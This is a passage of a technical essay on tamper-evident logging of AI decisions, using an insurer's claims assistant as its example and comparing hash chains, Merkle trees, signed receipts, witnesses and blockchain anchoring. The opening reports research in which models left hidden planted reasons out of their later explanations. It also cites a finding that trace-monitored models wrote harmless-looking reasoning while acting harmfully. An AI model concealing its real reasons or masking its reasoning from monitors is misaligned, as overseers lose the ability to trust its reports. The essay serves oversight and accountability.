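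The planted sentences clearly changed the lists, so the text in a trace can affect the answer. But the later explanations mostly gave other reasons, such as that the list favoured scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century.

The disclosure rates are probably too low. Hao and colleagues count 30,000 follow-up answers, one for every run with a planted reason, so they seem to include runs in which the model named the item and had no omission to explain. This would affect DeepSeek-R1's rate most. The researchers also counted an answer as disclosure only if it both restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. Even allowing for these points, disclosure of the hostile reason was rare. If all of DeepSeek-R1's disclosures came from runs that left the item out, its rate would rise only from 5.1% to about 7%. It is less certain how far the result extends beyond planted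 sentences and short lists to ordinary decisions, but in this experiment, someone who had kept the trace would have found the reason that the later account left out.

### The dispute over storing traces

Researchers disagree about whether the trace belongs in the record. The experts Singapore convened in May 2026 want developers of agents to log it, including how the agent divided up its goal, because investigators have to reconstruct the whole chain of steps after an incident. They also describe Google's approach of logging intermediate reasoning where feasible and securing the logs separately, because the logs may hold sensitive material that attracts attackers.

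Bindschaedler and colleagues excluded traces from the Agent Flight Recorder. They argue that traces are unstable because they vary between providers and versions, and that storing them raises concerns about privacy and intellectual property. Providers may also forbid customers by contract from logging traces.

The instability is a good reason not to build a record's format around the trace, but it is also a reason to save the text, since nobody can count on getting it again. The privacy objection is stronger than it may look because a trace can add unchecked guesses about the claimant, such as that she probably exaggerated, to a record that already contains her own statement.

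When an insurer rents its model, the provider may decide how much of the trace the insurer receives. Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their experiment because the public has no access to those models' traces. An insurer using such a model can keep only what it receives, and its record should state whether that was the full trace, a summary or nothing.

If the insurer has the trace and may keep it, it is probably best to encrypt it and store it separately, like the flight recorder's payloads, with only its hash in the decision record. At 2,000 tokens per trace, this adds 8 kB per decision, or 0.8 GB a day. The insurer should not use the stored traces to train the model to write more presentable ones. Hao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and others in which models whose reasoning was monitored during training produced harmless-looking traces while behaving harmfully.

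### Committing to the rule before using it

A frozen explanation doesn't show that the insurer settled on its rule before it saw the claim. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) treats that as part of procedural regularity, under which the decision-maker should apply the same rule to everyone, fix it before knowing whom it will affect, and be able to reproduce each decision from the rule and the inputs. No interested party should control any random choice.

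The main tool is the cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. In February, the insurer computes a short value from its model, instructions and settings, and publishes it somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. In November, it gives the court the files and an opening key, and the court can check that they are the same files as in February. An ordinary hash would also allow this check, but anyone could confirm a guess about short or predictable contents by hashing the guess and comparing the values. A commitment prevents this by mixing in secret random data.

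The insurer might still have sealed gibberish, or might refuse to produce the key. The court would know that something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that it could assume the missing file would have hurt the insurer's case.

Random choices need separate protection because an operator can rerun a random procedure thousands of times in minutes until the result suits them. If SHAP ranked the claimant's postcode first, the insurer could rerun it with new seeds until another feature came first, then record that seed. Every later check would pass, and the search might be short, given how often the leading feature changed in the five-run test. Kroll and colleagues would therefore prevent the operator from controlling the seed, for example by rolling dice in public, using random numbers published by a trusted institution, or mixing numbers from several parties who distrust one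 another.

In a reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) objected that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from wider social processes and not from the code. For example, an insurer could commit months ahead to treating every leak without a plumber's report as gradual, and apply that rule to everyone. It would still refuse more claims from people who can't afford a plumber.

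### Proving an explanation without showing the model

Opening a commitment reveals the model, which the insurer may want to keep secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Kroll and colleagues proposed using such proofs to show that a committed rule, applied to a committed input, gives a committed decision. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to explanations made with LIME.

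Under their method, the insurer would commit once to its scoring model's weights and to a random number, and would fix the LIME settings. The claimant's software would send her data with a random number of its own. The two numbers together would determine LIME's altered copies, so that neither side could steer them. The insurer would return the score, the explanation and a proof that the scores of the altered copies came from the committed weights and that the fitted sum is very close to the best possible one. The proof doesn't repeat the fitting, because checking a solution takes less work than finding it.

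Producing a proof took 1.17 minutes on a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. Checking it took 0.11 seconds, and the proof was 10.4 kB long. A variant that first looks for the nearest case in which the model would decide the other way took 4.85 minutes to produce a proof and 0.30 seconds to check it, and the proof was 18.3 kB long.

At 1.17 minutes each, computing proofs for 100,000 decisions a day would take about 81 such servers running around the clock, or fewer if each server can work on several proofs at once. The proofs would take up about as much space as the text of the decisions. It would presumably be enough to keep the inputs and both random numbers, and to compute proofs only for disputed claims.

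The neural networks in these tests had only two layers of 16 units, and so fewer than a thousand weights. A language model with 70 billion weights is roughly a hundred million times larger. The method therefore seems practical for a small scoring model, but the measurements provide almost no evidence about whether it would be practical for the assistant.

A valid proof shows that the insurer didn't use one model for the score and another for the explanation, or choose LIME settings to flatter the result. It doesn't show that LIME's simple sum describes the model well. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that an operator could train a biased model that still yields innocent explanations, and that ruling this out would require a further proof of how the model was trained. A network trained to behave like the two-part classifier of Slack and colleagues would pass if the insurer had committed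 to it in advance. The proof would also cover only the score, not the sentence about a weeks-long leak that the language model wrote to the claimant.

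## Writing the record and making changes detectable

The insurer has decided what belongs in the record of the March refusal. It still has to store the record before it sends the letter, in a way that makes later changes detectable.

### Storing the record before sending the letter

When a program saves something, the operating system usually holds the data in memory and copies it to disk a little later. This keeps programs fast, but a power failure erases anything still in memory. If the server loses power two seconds after the claims assistant sends the refusal, before the data is copied to disk, the claimant has a letter that the insurer has no record of writing. If the system holds data for up to 30 seconds, one power cut could erase the records of about 35 decisions.

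A program can prevent this by forcing each record to disk and waiting for confirmation before it releases the letter. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how long the wait takes in RuntimeGuard-AI V2, an August 2026 prototype that checks requests to an AI system against a fixed policy and records each verdict. An earlier paper on RuntimeGuard-AI described a version that logged in the background, and reported speeds that the released program did not reproduce. Beshane rebuilt the program on the view that if an answer is released before a durable record exists, a crash can always leave that answer unrecorded, and no queue or cryptographic proof can prevent this.

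| What the program does before it answers | Median time | 99% of requests finish within | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy, keeps no record | 0.9 µs | 3.1 µs | 1.7 million |
| Signs a record and leaves it with the operating system (buffered) | 141.9 µs | 238 µs | 27,193 |
| Forces the record's data to disk | 16.0 ms | 34 ms | 240 |
| Forces the data and the file's details to disk | 16.0 ms | 30 ms | 244 |

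These figures come from one Apple M4 Pro computer with four workers sending 2,048-byte requests, and each is the median of 20 runs of 1,000 requests. Most of the 16 milliseconds is time spent waiting in a queue, because the program writes one record at a time to keep them in order. The median time per request was about 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight, while total throughput stayed near 243 requests a second.

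The insurer's 100,000 decisions a day average 1.2 a second. If they all arrived within eight working hours, the rate would be 3.5 a second, about a seventieth of the 242 a second this computer achieved. Nobody would notice the extra 4 milliseconds either, since a language model typically takes seconds to write 500 tokens. An insurer of this size therefore has little reason not to force every record to disk. For a large public chatbot, 242 a second may be too few, because it amounts to only 21 million a day. Its operator could spread the log over many machines, or put several records in each forced write, though the earliest records would then have to wait for the rest.

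The benchmark is narrow. Its policy was a single set of text patterns, no language model ran, and the requests did not cross a network. Times will differ on other disks. Beshane also assumes that the disk and operating system behave as documented. If a disk confirmed a write while the data was still in its own memory, the confirmation would be worthless.

If a write fails, RuntimeGuard-AI V2 stops taking requests to avoid a gap in the numbering. For the insurer, a full disk would hold up every letter until someone fixed it. Refusal letters can wait an hour, but a system advising ambulance crews might need to keep answering even when it can't write a record. When the program restarts after a crash, it removes a half-written final record but rejects the log if any complete record is damaged. It also checks that the record numbers run from zero without a break. Recovery took about a second for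 100,000 records, which is one day's work at the insurer.

An explanation can take longer to compute than the output it explains. If the SHAP figures for the scoring model take another ten seconds, the insurer can either hold the letter until they are ready or write them afterwards to a separate record that refers to the first. It should not add them to the existing record, because a reviewer could not tell that addition from tampering.

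### Signed receipts

RuntimeGuard-AI V2 returns a signed receipt for every record. It contains the request's identifier and fingerprint, the record's fingerprint, its number in the log, and a field that shows whether the forced write had finished. With buffered writing, this field is always "false", so a caller can't mistake a record in memory for one on disk.

The insurer could print the receipt, or a code that contains it, on the claimant's letter. In November she could then demand the record by the number on her receipt. An edited record would not match the receipt's fingerprint. If the insurer replied that a crash in March had destroyed the record, the receipt would at least show that the insurer's own software had confirmed the write. She would have to get the insurer's public key from somewhere other than the receipt, because a forger could sign a fake receipt with his own key and enclose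 the matching public key.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed these particular bytes. If the insurer had quietly switched to a cheaper model in February while its software went on writing the old model's name into each record, every signature would still be valid. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 records the model name, the user's identity and the time that it receives from the calling program, but does not verify them. The earlier version included a circuit for zero-knowledge proofs, but it was a dummy, and Beshane removed it. To prove that a particular model had run, the insurer would need either special hardware that reports a hash of the program it is running or a real proof of the computation, which so far is practical only for very small networks.

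Someone who stole the signing key in June could sign a record backdated to 10 March, and the prototype has no procedure yet for revoking a stolen key. To rule out backdating, a reviewer needs evidence of the record's position among the others.

### A hash chain in small numbers

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the one before it, which fixes the order of the records as well as their contents. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses two-digit numbers. Four records have the fingerprints 12, 35, 41 and 10, and the second is the water-damage refusal. The chain starts from 0, and we get each new chain value by multiplying the previous one by seven, adding the record's fingerprint, and keeping the last two digits.

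Now suppose that in June an employee rewrites the reason for the refusal, and its fingerprint changes from 35 to 36.

| Record | Fingerprint in March | Chain value in March | Fingerprint after the edit | Chain value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 (the refusal) | 35 | 19 | 36 | 20 |
| 3 | 41 | 74 | 41 | 81 |
| 4 | 10 | 28 | 10 | 77 |

If the employee changes only the text, a check fails because 7 × 12 + 36 ends in 20 and the stored value is 19. If the employee then corrects the 19 to 20, the third record no longer matches, because it still contains 19 as the previous record's value. To remove every contradiction, the employee has to recompute the chain to the end, which makes the final value 77. Anyone who wrote down 28 in March can then tell that one of the four records has changed.

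The toy function lets the employee hide one change by making another, which a real hash function must prevent. If the employee also alters the third record so that its fingerprint falls by seven, from 41 to 34, the third chain value is 74 again and the chain ends on 28 as before. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change. Kao (2026) gives the formal argument in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*. If two different chains of the same length end on the same value, then at the last step where their inputs differ, two different inputs produced the same hash. So anyone who could alter a chain without changing its last value could also find two inputs with the same hash, which a good hash function makes infeasible.

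The employee's other option, recomputing everything, is feasible. The recording program that Nakrani describes took between 22 and 39 microseconds to add a record in tests. At that rate, the insurer could rebuild the chain over all 24.5 million decisions since March in 9 to 16 minutes. Signing every record would stop an outsider from doing this, but the insurer has the key. A hash chain by itself therefore protects against accidents and against people who can reach a few records but not the whole file. It protects against the insurer only if someone else has kept a chain value from before the edit.

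Nakrani also tested the program with 2,000 alterations (500 each of edits, deletions, reorderings and insertions), and it detected all of them. None of the attacks rebuilt the rest of the chain, a case Nakrani leaves to future work. A chain that has lost only its last record is still valid, so the perfect score for deletions presumably means that the test removed records from other places or that the checking code was given the expected number of records.

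### Four records in a Merkle tree

Long chains are also inefficient to check. A reviewer who knows today's last value and wants proof that the March refusal is in the chain behind it has to go through every record in between. With 24.5 million fingerprints of 32 bytes each, the reviewer has to receive 784 MB to confirm one letter.

A Merkle tree gets round this by combining the hashes in pairs. With the same four fingerprints and the same toy function (seven times the left value plus the right value, last two digits), it looks like this:

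```
             30
           /    \
         19      97
        /  \    /  \
      12   35  41   10
```

Combining 12 and 35 gives 19, combining 41 and 10 gives 97, and combining those two results gives the root, 30. If the refusal's fingerprint changes from 35 to 36, the value above it becomes 20 and the root becomes 37. The right half of the tree doesn't change.

To prove that the refusal is in the log, the insurer gives the reviewer the record and two numbers, 12 and 97. The reviewer computes the record's fingerprint (35), combines 12 with 35 to get 19, then 19 with 97 to get 30, and compares the result with the root. In this procedure, called a proof of inclusion, the reviewer never sees the other three records. With the toy function, the insurer could cheat by presenting the edited record and sending 90 instead of 97, since 7 × 20 + 90 also ends in 30. With SHA-256, it could not practically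 find a number that works.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of one day's 100,000 records, the proof is 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. For a log of all 24.5 million records since March, it is 25 hashes, or 800 bytes, whereas the chain needed 784 MB.

Computer scientists had long used such trees for data that does not change. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) adapted them to logs that keep growing. For a log of 80 million events, they compare a hash chain's trace of about 800 MB with a 3 KB proof from their prototype, which handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core.

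A growing log needs a second kind of proof, because an operator could publish a valid root every day and still replace an old record in between. In the small example, suppose a reviewer noted the root, 19, when the log held only the first two records. Two records later the root is 30, and the insurer sends the reviewer the number 97. Since 19 and 97 combine to 30, the longer log must begin with the same two records. Crosby and Wallach call this an incremental proof, and their tree produces a short one between any two versions of a log.

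They also insist that somebody has to ask for these proofs. If an operator knows that nobody will ever check a particular root, it can change the records beneath it undetected, however good the mathematics. Their design assumes at least one honest auditor and relies on the people who submit records to send each new signed root to auditors immediately. Few claimants would do this for an insurance letter, so the insurer's software would have to do it for them. Claimants would then have to place some of the trust in the insurer that the proofs were meant to replace.

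RuntimeGuard-AI V2 uses trees alongside its receipts. It can gather 100,000 records into a tree and sign the root in 97 milliseconds. A reviewer's computer can then check a proof of inclusion in about 4 microseconds and the signature in about 26. The insurer can therefore seal a whole day's records in about a tenth of a second, after the letters have been sent.

When a tree has an odd number of records, Beshane's program pairs the last one with a copy of itself. A tree with three records therefore has the same root as if the third had been entered twice, so a reviewer cannot tell from the root alone whether the insurer decided that claim once or twice. To remove this ambiguity, the program includes the number of records in the statement it signs. It also hashes records differently from the values higher up in the tree, so that nobody can pass off one of those values as a record.

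### Which layer catches which kind of tampering

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their Agent Flight Recorder by adding one protection at a time. They generated a log of 10,000 invented agent actions and tampered with it by editing an event, deleting one, swapping the order of events, or creating a fork. In a fork, an operator shows different reviewers two versions of a log, each internally consistent. They tried each attack at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its end. The table shows the share of attacks that the check detected, the median time, and the storage per event.

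| Protection | Edits | Deletions | Reordering | Forks | Time per event | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs | 272 |
| Structured records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs | 476 |
| With a hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs | 477 |
| With Merkle trees of 100 events | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs | 512 |
| With roots held outside | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs | 512 |

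The 90% represents nine positions out of ten and is not a general detection rate. The chain missed the last event in the log because no later event contained its hash. An intruder may well most want to remove that event, because it could record the break-in. The Merkle layer caught this case because it had already stored the event's hash when it closed the batch of 100.

This depends on two conditions that the test happened to meet. First, the last event must belong to a closed batch. It always did in the test because 10,000 is a multiple of 100, but a real log will usually end partway through a batch. At the insurer's average rate, a batch of 100 takes about 86 seconds to fill, and until then only the chain protects the newest record. Second, the stored hashes must be out of the attacker's reach, because somebody who controlled the whole machine could rebuild the trees along with the records,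 just as they could rebuild a chain.

Neither the chain nor the trees detected forks, because each version of a forked log passes all their checks. The insurer might show the court a log in which the leak had gone on for weeks, and show the regulator one in which the claimant had missed a deadline. The final configuration compared each version's roots with roots that the recorder had published on a blockchain, which is one form of anchoring, and identified the false version at all ten positions. None of the configurations raised a false alarm.

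The times and sizes in the table include plain logging, which takes 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event. The full system's protection adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes to that. For the insurer, the extra storage comes to about 24 MB a day if each decision is one event. Roughly one event in a hundred takes longer because it closes a batch. Building the tree then takes about 4 milliseconds, or 30 if the program also prepares and signs the message for publishing the root.

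Bindschaedler and colleagues repeated the timing on 38 events from real runs of a coding agent, where the full system added about 14 microseconds to the 2.4 microseconds a plain log took. The detection test used only the invented events, but this matters little because a changed byte changes the hash whatever the byte means. The timings probably exclude forcing each event to disk, which alone took about 4 milliseconds on Beshane's computer, more than 80 times the recorder's 48 microseconds. For the insurer, then, almost all the time needed to record good evidence is spent waiting for the disk rather than on cryptography.

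### When someone takes over the machine

Suppose an intruder gains full control of the insurer's server at noon on 20 June. The intruder can then use the server's signing key, extend its chain and build its trees, so they can add any entry they like in the proper form. The insurer can now hope to protect only what the server wrote before noon.

In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) describe a method that requires little computation and protects log entries written before an attacker takes control of the machine. The attacker cannot read those entries, or change or destroy them without detection. Schemes of this kind use a secret key that changes after each entry. The server computes the next key from the current one with a one-way function, then erases the current one. A separate, trusted machine holds the first key and can compute all the others.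 An intruder who breaks in at noon finds only the noon key and cannot use it to compute the keys that protected the eleven o'clock entries.

Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for their recorder and make no guarantees about entries written after a takeover. A reviewer therefore has to find out when the takeover happened, which may not be clear from the log. The March refusal is sound evidence if the intruder broke in during June, but if they had been inside since February, it might be a fabrication that the server sealed correctly.

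This approach suits a company that wants to protect itself from intruders. It is less useful to the claimant, because the insurer owns both the server and the trusted machine that holds the first key. Crosby and Wallach treat whoever keeps the log as untrusted from the first entry, which fits a dispute between the insurer and its customer much better. Their method requires the insurer to keep proving, as the log grows, that it has not changed earlier entries. But like a mirrored copy, it cannot show whether an entry was true when the insurer wrote it.

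### Write-once storage and the rule for American brokers

A reviewer can use hashes to detect that a record has changed, but not to recover the original. Write-once storage prevents changes by saving each record once and blocking every attempt to overwrite or erase it until a set date. People can still read the record as often as they like.

American stockbrokers have long used this kind of storage under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, which governs how they keep records. In 1997 the SEC amended the rule to let brokers use write-once optical disks, and required a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable" format (Federal Register, 1997). In 2003 it accepted ordinary disks if hardware and software together prevented overwriting, and in 2019 it accepted software alone.

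The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) gave brokers an alternative to write-once storage from 2023. Firms had complained that they ran expensive write-once systems only to satisfy the rule, while they did their real work in databases that changed all day. SEC staff also normally asked for records from the working databases, which are easier to search, and turned to the write-once copies when they suspected that someone had altered a record.

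The current rule in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, lets a broker choose between write-once storage and a complete audit trail with timestamps. The trail must show every modification and deletion, when it happened and who made it, if a person did. It must also allow the firm to recreate the original record. Either way, the firm needs a backup or other redundancy, and its system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately. A senior officer, or a third party with no ties to the firm, must promise in writing to hand over records if the firm fails to.

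Some trade associations wanted a looser rule requiring only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC rejected this because an examiner could not test it. With the audit trail, an examiner can pick a record that the firm has modified and ask for the original. A reviewer could test the insurer the same way, by having the insurer's staff edit a dummy claim and asking the next day for both versions and the name of the person who made the change.

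The rule covers the final versions of records that brokers are required to keep. It does not cover drafts or insurers' letters. Write-once storage would probably be simpler for the insurer, because a finished decision record never needs to change in the normal course of business and a separate copy costs little at 1 GB a day. The main drawback is that the insurer could not easily remove a record that it had a duty to delete.

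Both options still require some trust in the people who run the system. Crosby and Wallach point out that write-once appliances are secure only as long as they work correctly, whereas the keeper of a cryptographic log has to prove that the log is working correctly. An administrator with physical access might also replace the disks. The audit trail has a similar gap. The rule doesn't require hashes, so someone who can edit both the record and the trail might leave no sign of the change. The insurer could narrow this gap by hash-chaining the trail's entries too, so that anyone who held an earlier chain value could detect the edit.

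## Keeping a second copy outside the operator's control

An insurer that holds the only copy of its log can edit a record and then rebuild the whole chain. Restoring an old backup is easier, and Beshane expressly leaves it outside his guarantees. If the insurer restored its backup of 9 March, the log would end the day before the water-damage refusal, and every hash, signature and record number in it would be correct. The insurer might also lose the log in a fire or a botched move to a new database.

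A mirror helps in all these cases, though how much depends on what the outside holder has. With a copy of the letter, the reviewer can read it even after the insurer has deleted its own. With only a fingerprint of the log, the reviewer can still tell that the log has shrunk, or that the insurer has shown the court one history and the regulator another. (Engineers also use "mirroring" for sending live traffic to a second model to test it, which is a different practice.)

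### What the outside holder keeps

The insurer could send a complete copy of each decision record to an organisation it does not control, such as an archive that works for the regulator. If the insurer's store burned down, a reviewer could still read every record from the copy. This doubles the storage from 10 kB to 20 kB per decision. Storing a year of copies still costs only a few dollars a month, plus whatever the holder charges. The copy has to include any shared documents that the records identify only by hash. A copy in a cloud account that the insurer's staff administer is only a backup, since they can delete it.

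The drawback of a full copy is that a second organisation can read 100,000 people's claims a day. To avoid this, the insurer can encrypt each record before sending it and leave the key with somebody else, such as a notary. Neither the second organisation nor the key holder can then read the claims alone. Encryption adds only a few dozen bytes per record. Everything is recoverable as long as the copy and the key both survive, so the insurer must not keep the only key on its own server, where a fire could destroy it.

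Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so that opening the March refusal does not open everyone else's file as well. From one master secret, the recorder computes a key for each batch of events, and from the batch key and an event's identifier it computes a key for that event. Nobody can run the computation backwards, so the notary could give the court the key to the March refusal without letting it open the other 99 records in the batch. With the batch key, however, the court could open all 100. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore claim this protection only for audits in which the operator cooperates, not for cases in which a court compels it to hand over the batch key.

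An insurer that only wants changes to be detectable can send much less. One root for every 100 decisions takes 32 bytes, or about a third of a byte per decision. If the insurer then loses its store, the holder can't recover any letters or even a list of the claims from the roots. A reviewer can use a root only to check a copy of a record that has survived elsewhere, and also needs the other hashes in that record's proof of inclusion. Sending the hash of every record takes 32 bytes per decision and lets a reviewer check a surviving copy without those other hashes.

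The claimant cannot check her letter against such a hash, because the hash covers the whole record, including instructions and documents she has never seen. If the insurer also hashed the letter separately, she could show that her copy matches the one it recorded.

The policyholder can hold some of the evidence herself if the insurer prints a signed receipt on her letter. If a fire destroyed the stored record, she would still have the letter and the insurer's signed confirmation that a record with a certain hash existed, but the system prompt and the policy clauses would be lost. Receipts protect only people who keep their letters, and a researcher who wants to measure the assistant's error rate can't collect them from 100,000 households.

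| What leaves the insurer | What a reviewer can recover if the insurer loses its store | Extra storage per decision | Total as a multiple of 10 kB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Everything | 10 kB | 2 |
| Encrypted copy, key held elsewhere | Everything, if the key survives | 10 kB and a few dozen bytes | 2 |
| Hash of each record | No text | 32 bytes | 1.003 |
| Root of every 100 records | No text | 0.32 bytes | 1.00003 |
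| Receipt kept by the claimant | Her letter, and proof that a record existed | None for the insurer | 1 |

Because storage is this cheap, the insurer should probably keep the encrypted copy and also give claimants receipts. The main drawback is that the insurer may later have a duty to delete a claimant's data from a store it does not control.

### How long the copy can wait

Before sending each letter, the insurer can wait for the holder to confirm that it has a copy. The round trip to the holder's server takes perhaps a twentieth of a second, which is little compared with the seconds a model needs to write the text. But if that server fails, the insurer can't send letters until it is working again.

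Most operators would probably rather copy in batches, which leaves new records without a second copy until the next batch. If the assistant refuses the claim at ten in the morning and the copy goes out at midnight, the insurer's staff have 14 hours in which they can rewrite the record and rebuild the chain, and the holder would then receive the altered version as the original. A fire at eleven in the evening would destroy 23 hours of records, or about 96,000 decisions. Hourly copying reduces the number at risk to about 4,200, and copying every 100 seconds reduces it to about 116.

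Sending the hash at once and the text overnight is a good compromise. If someone edits the record at noon, the holder will notice because the text won't match the hash it received by 10:01. A fire at noon would still destroy the text, but the insurer's ordinary backups should cover much of that risk.

Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that an operator may deliberately delay sending copies. An insurer that made an embarrassing mistake in the morning could report a connection fault and use the afternoon to alter its records. Somebody has to check that the copies arrive on schedule and ask about any that don't. The holder should also use its own clock to record when each copy arrives.

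### Where to anchor a root

A root is useful as evidence only if the reviewer can trust whoever kept it. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare four kinds of anchor by what a reviewer has to trust. The reviewer will also want to know whether an anchor would expose a fork.

| Anchor | What the reviewer has to trust | Would it expose a fork? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest sent to another party | The insurer's signing key | Only if the recipients compare what they received |
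| Timestamping authority | The authority | No |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or a group of outside witnesses | Yes, with enough honest witnesses |
| Public blockchain | That the chain stays available and nobody can rewrite it | Yes, if every reviewer looks up the same account |

A signed digest is the simplest method. Each evening the insurer signs the day's root and sends it to the regulator, for example. The regulator has to keep it and needs the insurer's public key to check it. Amazon's CloudTrail service issues such digests for its cloud logs. They are good evidence in a dispute between two Amazon customers, but much weaker in a dispute with Amazon itself.

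A timestamping authority receives the root and returns a signed statement of the root and the time. The insurer then cannot invent a log in November and date it March, unless the authority helps. Some authorities link every timestamp to the one before and publish the latest value in a newspaper, so they cannot backdate anything themselves. But the authority does not check whether one root is consistent with another, so the insurer could get two incompatible logs timestamped on the same afternoon in March and present whichever suited it in November.

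### Certificate Transparency and its witnesses

The best-known transparency logs protect web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate signed by a company called a certification authority. If an authority mistakenly signs one for an impostor, the impostor can pose as the bank, and the bank may never find out. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs where the bank can look for such certificates. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies its second version, an experimental protocol.

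A certificate authority submits each certificate to a log, and the log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log's Merkle tree within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. Browsers can refuse certificates without these timestamps. The operator signs the tree's new root at intervals, and programs called monitors download the new entries and check that they produce that root. A monitor run for a bank also looks for certificates in the bank's name. Once the maximum merge delay has passed, anyone who has a timestamp can demand a proof that the certificate is in the tree. If the operator cannot supply one, the signed timestamp is evidence that it broke its promise.

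The operator may also answer requests with a root as old as the maximum merge delay, so an impostor could use a certificate for up to twice that period before a monitor could see it.

Insurers could have a similar log for refusals, run by a regulator or a trade body. The main difference is that claims, unlike certificates, are not public, so the log would have to contain hashes. Monitors could check that no entry disappeared, but they could not spot a bad refusal by reading it, as a bank can spot a false certificate. Privacy also affects how proofs should be delivered. Laurie and colleagues note that a browser that asks a log for a proof reveals which site its user is visiting, so they would rather have the site supply it. Similarly, the insurer should send the claimant her proof, so that she doesn't have to tell the log's operator which refusal she is disputing.

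The operator of a transparency log can also fork it, showing inconsistent versions to different users. Laurie and colleagues concede that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Users could expose a fork by comparing the roots they have received, which engineers call gossip, but the specification does not define how they should do it.

Witnesses provide an organised form of gossip. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness stores the last root it signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking a proof that the longer log begins with the same records. One witness can establish that a log has only grown. But an operator could show different versions to different witnesses, so reviewers should require signatures from a set number of witnesses in a known group.

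If there are 15 witnesses and reviewers require eight signatures, two versions of a log need 16 signatures in total, so at least one witness must have signed both. An honest witness would refuse to do that, but one dishonest witness could be enough for a fork. If reviewers require 12 signatures, the two versions need 24, so at least nine witnesses must have signed both. However, the log then cannot get enough signatures when four witnesses are offline, whereas with eight required it can still get enough with seven offline.

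Transparency.dev reports that its custodians have installed 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small computers built to act as witnesses. One team, TrustFabric, operates all of them, and transparency.dev counts the network as a single "reputational unit", so a fault or a bad decision in that team could affect all 15. In April 2026 transparency.dev offered witnesses for testing and was still preparing one for production use. An insurer could experiment with witnesses now, but it might be unwise to promise a court that they will always be available. Witnesses do not check the content of entries, so they would sign the root of a log even if it recorded refusals that never happened.

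The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda describes newer transparency logs that would suit the insurer better than Certificate Transparency. The organisation that produces the entries also runs the log, as the insurer would. Users check proof that an entry is in the log instead of relying on a promise to include it, and these logs protect better against forks.

Logs can also close before a dispute ends. Let's Encrypt has ended the logs it ran on the older interface, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*. Laurie and colleagues ask an operator that closes a log to publish a final signed root and to keep answering requests until the log's certificates have expired or appear in other logs. Unlike a certificate, a refusal letter has no expiry date, and an appeal may come years later. The insurer should therefore save each proof and signed root on receipt, and preferably use more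 than one log.

### What a public blockchain costs

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep copies of, so no one party can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote a small program for Ethereum, one of the largest public blockchains, that stores each batch's root on the chain with a link to the previous one, but no text about any decision.

Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. Over 100 transactions on a test network, storing one root used 91,800 units on average. To turn this into dollars, the researchers assumed a gas price of 30 billionths of an ether (Ethereum's currency) on the main chain and $2,500 per ether:

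91,800 × 0.00000003 × $2,500 = $6.885 per root

They also priced a secondary chain, which processes transactions in bulk and settles them on the main chain. They assumed gas there costs one three-thousandth of the main-chain price, so a root costs about a quarter of a cent. The table gives the projected cost of anchoring 100,000 events that arrive at one per second. The exposure window is the time in which an attacker could change a record before its root reaches the chain.

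| Events per root | Exposure window | Roots needed | Secondary chain | Main chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 100 | $0.23 | $688.50 |

At 100,000 decisions a day and 100 decisions per root, the insurer would pay about $840 a year on the secondary chain and $2.5 million on the main one. Posting one root a day on the main chain would cost about $2,500 a year, with an exposure window of up to 24 hours. These figures are illustrative because the gas price and the value of ether fluctuate. Even the cheapest option would cost about ten times as much as storing a second copy of the full text of a year's decisions for a year.

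On many secondary chains, one operator puts the transactions in order, so new roots may be late if its computer fails. Users can usually submit them through the main chain instead, and roots already anchored stay valid.

The reviewer also has to know which account on the chain belongs to the insurer, because an insurer with two accounts could anchor a different history in each. The insurer should therefore announce its account in advance, for example in a signed statement to the regulator. If two roots for the same batch appear under that account, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

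Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain justified mainly when the parties have not agreed beforehand on someone neutral. They think a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have agreed on someone, though they did not test the other kinds of anchor. An insurer has a regulator, so it probably doesn't need a blockchain. A blockchain is easier to justify when an insurer in one country disputes the actions of a broker's agent in another, and neither accepts the other's regulator.

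### Decisions that nobody recorded

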